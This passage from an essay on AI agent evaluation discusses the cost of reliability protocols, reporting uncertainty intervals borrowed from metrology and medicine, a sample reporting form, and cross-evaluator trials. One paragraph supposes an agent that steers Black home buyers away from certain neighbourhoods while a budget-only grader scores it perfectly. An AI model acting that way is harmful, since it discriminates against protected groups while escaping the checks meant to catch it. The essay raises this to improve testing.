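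Cost is a greater obstacle to the common set than to the reporting rule. The full Princeton protocol takes at least 12 passes over a benchmark: five under ordinary conditions, five with reworded requests, one with faulty tools and one with altered data formats. The six headline figures proposed earlier need six passes. The table uses the earlier estimate of about $8 of output tokens per run for GPT-6.2 Astra and excludes input tokens and grading.

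| What the evaluator measures on GAIA's 165 tasks | Runs | Cost for one model | Cost for 30 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with an interval | 165 | $1,320 | $39,600 |
| The same, plus pass^5 on a random third of the tasks | 385 | $3,080 | $92,400 |
| The six headline figures | 990 | $7,920 | $237,600 |
| The full protocol | 1,980 | $15,840 | $475,200 |

The full protocol would cost an independent evaluator nearly half a million dollars on one benchmark, and more as new models came out. Repeating only a third of the tasks is a reasonable compromise, but for a pass^5 of 63%, it would widen the margin from about ±7 points on all 165 tasks to about ±13 on 55.

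Buyers also need different figures. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations asked NIST to include tests for discrimination in fields such as housing, lending and employment, with results broken down by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics. The six headline figures would not reveal such discrimination. An agent that always steered Black home buyers away from certain neighbourhoods could have a perfect pass^5 if the grader checked only that the houses were within budget. An evaluator could detect the steering by repeating each request with only the home buyer's race changed, which adds a pass through the requests for every group compared.

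NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft method for organisations to design their own assessments, because uses of AI vary so widely. That variation is a good argument against a common set that tries to cover everything, but a bank and a housing agency could still share a few core metrics and add their own tests. They could also follow the same reporting rule, since a measured difference between two groups needs an uncertainty interval as much as an accuracy score does.

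Fixed rules can preserve mistakes. The Princeton comment cites the preprint of the reliability study, and the team later corrected the preprint's formula for outcome consistency. If NIST had copied the original formula into a final standard, evaluators might still be scoring every task with mixed results as zero. Some methods are also unfinished. In November 2025, NIST was still working out how to carry measurement uncertainty through CoRIx, its measure of robustness (NIST, 2025).

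Outside evaluators often lack access to unreleased models and to results on individual test items. A developer that grants access can attach conditions, as OpenAI did when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What measurement science and medicine did

Laboratories that measure physical quantities once had a similar problem, because they stated uncertainty in different ways. In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures asked its bureau to find a common approach. The bureau sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories, and 21 replied. Almost all wanted a common procedure, but they disagreed on what it should be. Experts from 11 laboratories wrote a short recommendation in 1980, and seven international organisations published the full *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* in 1993.

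Under the guide, a laboratory lists every important source of uncertainty and expresses each as a standard deviation. It can estimate each one statistically from repeated observations (Type A) or from other information, such as an instrument's certificate or expert judgement (Type B). If the sources are independent and add directly to the result, the laboratory squares the standard deviations, adds them and takes the square root. It can then multiply this combined standard deviation by a stated factor, often 2, to give a wider range.

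The same method could cover some errors that ordinary intervals for AI scores leave out. Suppose an agent scores 80% on 165 tasks, with a standard error of 2.8 points for similar tasks. Suppose also that the AI judge's mistakes could move the score by up to 3 points in either direction, and that the evaluator considers every value in that range equally likely. Those values have a standard deviation of 3/√3, or 1.7 points. The combined uncertainty is √(2.8<sup>2</sup> + 1.7<sup>2</sup>) = 3.3 points, and doubling it gives ±6.6, compared with ±5.5 from the standard error alone. The ±6.6 range depends partly on judgement, so the evaluator should not call it a confidence interval.

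Laboratories could adopt the guide without first settling every statistical argument. NIST's instructions for this approach require them to list each component of uncertainty, state how they evaluated it and give the basis for any stated level of confidence. For Type A components, NIST accepts any valid statistical method. AI evaluators could copy this arrangement. Miller could then use a different formula from Bowyer's team, as long as each named the formula in their reports. The Princeton researchers note that AI 800-2 already draws on a later NIST guide to measurement uncertainty.

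The guide also spread because laboratories had practical reasons to use it. National laboratories rely on each other's measurements for trade and compare their results, so a laboratory that understates its uncertainty risks being found out. Commercial laboratories whose customers want accredited results have to meet ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, which requires them to evaluate measurement uncertainty.

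AI evaluation lacks most of these conditions. Laboratories agree on what mass is, and they get almost the same result whoever weighs a one-kilogram weight. Evaluators have not agreed on whether a score describes one set of tasks or all similar tasks, and the score also depends on the harness. Developers can train a model on earlier tests, and those that test their own models gain from a higher score, whereas a calibration laboratory usually gains nothing from a heavier weight. The guide took 16 years to produce, which is too slow for products that developers replace within months.

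Medical researchers used a lighter method, a reporting checklist. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, has 27 items for studies of clinical prediction models and updates a 2015 version to cover machine learning better. Researchers who follow it report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. Medical journals can enforce such checklists by requiring authors to submit a completed one with each paper. Companies can announce AI models without going through a journal, so a large buyer or a leaderboard operator would have to enforce the rule instead.

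### A practicable order of work

Evaluators should first agree on what a headline figure estimates. Performance on tasks similar to those tested is the better default for buyers, and ISED has already defined its intervals this way. An evaluator could still report performance on the tested items alone, if the figure is labeled as such. If the evaluator didn't choose the items at random, the report should state that the margin treats them as a random sample.

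The next step is a short list of required fields. A three-page template already exists for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, and its developers consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A form for reliability could be shorter still. The example below uses Agent C, the invented booking agent from earlier, with some further invented details:

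| Field | Entry for Agent C |
|---|---|
| Claim | Success on booking and refund tasks similar to those tested |
| Items | 400 tasks, version 1.0, none excluded |
| Runs | Five per task in the original wording, one reworded |
| System | Model version, harness, reasoning effort and host |
| Scoring | Full credit only, from the final state of the database |
| Result | 80%, 95% interval 77% to 83%, with runs grouped by task |
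| Errors outside the interval | Wrong stored answers: a person found 2 in a random 100 tasks |
| Evaluator | Outside company, paid by the developer |
| Item results | Available to buyers on request |

Before buyers make the common set a condition of purchase, several evaluators should test the same agent on the same items, which should be new to developers. Industrial laboratories run such trials to measure how precise a test method is, and ASTM, a standards organisation, publishes a procedure for them. NIST's AITE programme could host a trial if it expanded to agents.

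Suppose six evaluators each run an agent five times on the same 165 tasks, and their scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. With the run variance of 0.04 used earlier, chance differences between runs would alone produce a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Differences in how the evaluators ran the test would account for the rest, a standard deviation of √(3<sup>2</sup> − 0.7<sup>2</sup>) = 2.9 points. Two evaluators' scores would then have to differ by about 1.96 × √2 × 3 = 8 points for the gap to be evidence that one of them had made an unusual error.

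Six evaluators are enough to reveal a serious problem but not to measure it well, since the 95% interval for that standard deviation would run from about 1.9 to 7.4 points. The trial would also help settle which figures belong in the common set, because a figure isn't ready to be a headline metric if evaluators can't get similar values for the same agent.

The agreed set then needs version numbers and a fixed date for review. The Network recommends a numbering system in which the first number changes when the design of an evaluation changes significantly. Scores with different first numbers should count as results from different tests, and evaluators should run a few models on both versions to show how much the change affects scores. Evaluators should also prepare for the judge model to change. NFHA found in its own housing evaluation that a provider could withdraw the judge model and break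 the procedure. An evaluator who keeps records of past runs can have the old and new judges grade the same records before the provider withdraws the old one.

Outside reruns should come last, because nobody can interpret a disagreement until the joint trial has shown how much careful evaluators normally differ. An outside evaluator can rerun a random sample of the tests. If four of a developer's 40 published scores are badly inflated, a sample of five has a 43% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of ten has a 70% chance. The evaluator should choose the sample after the developer has published its scores. For a model already on sale, the reruns may need little more than the recorded settings and a budget. For an unreleased model, they need an agreement with the developer, which should let the evaluator publish its scores even when they are lower than the developer's.
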